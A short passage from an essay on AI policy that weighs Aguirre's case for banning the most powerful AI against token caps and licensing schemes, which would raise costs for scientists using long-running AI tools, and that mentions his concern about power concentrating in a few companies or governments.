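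Aguirre argues that society may lose surprisingly little by giving up the most powerful AI, because scientists with good AI tools can still make rapid progress. Aguirre accepts some losses, including a longer wait for cures to diseases. But the argument concerns a ban on AI that could replace people altogether, under caps that would have allowed every project described here. It doesn't carry over to a limit of 10 or 100 million tokens, which would take long-running tools away from those scientists.

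Aguirre also worries that powerful AI will concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and suggests publicly funded AI development and risk-based tiers of access. Public funding would also matter for a licensing scheme, because a mathematician with a licence to repeat the Fermat run would still have to pay $240,000 for the tokens.
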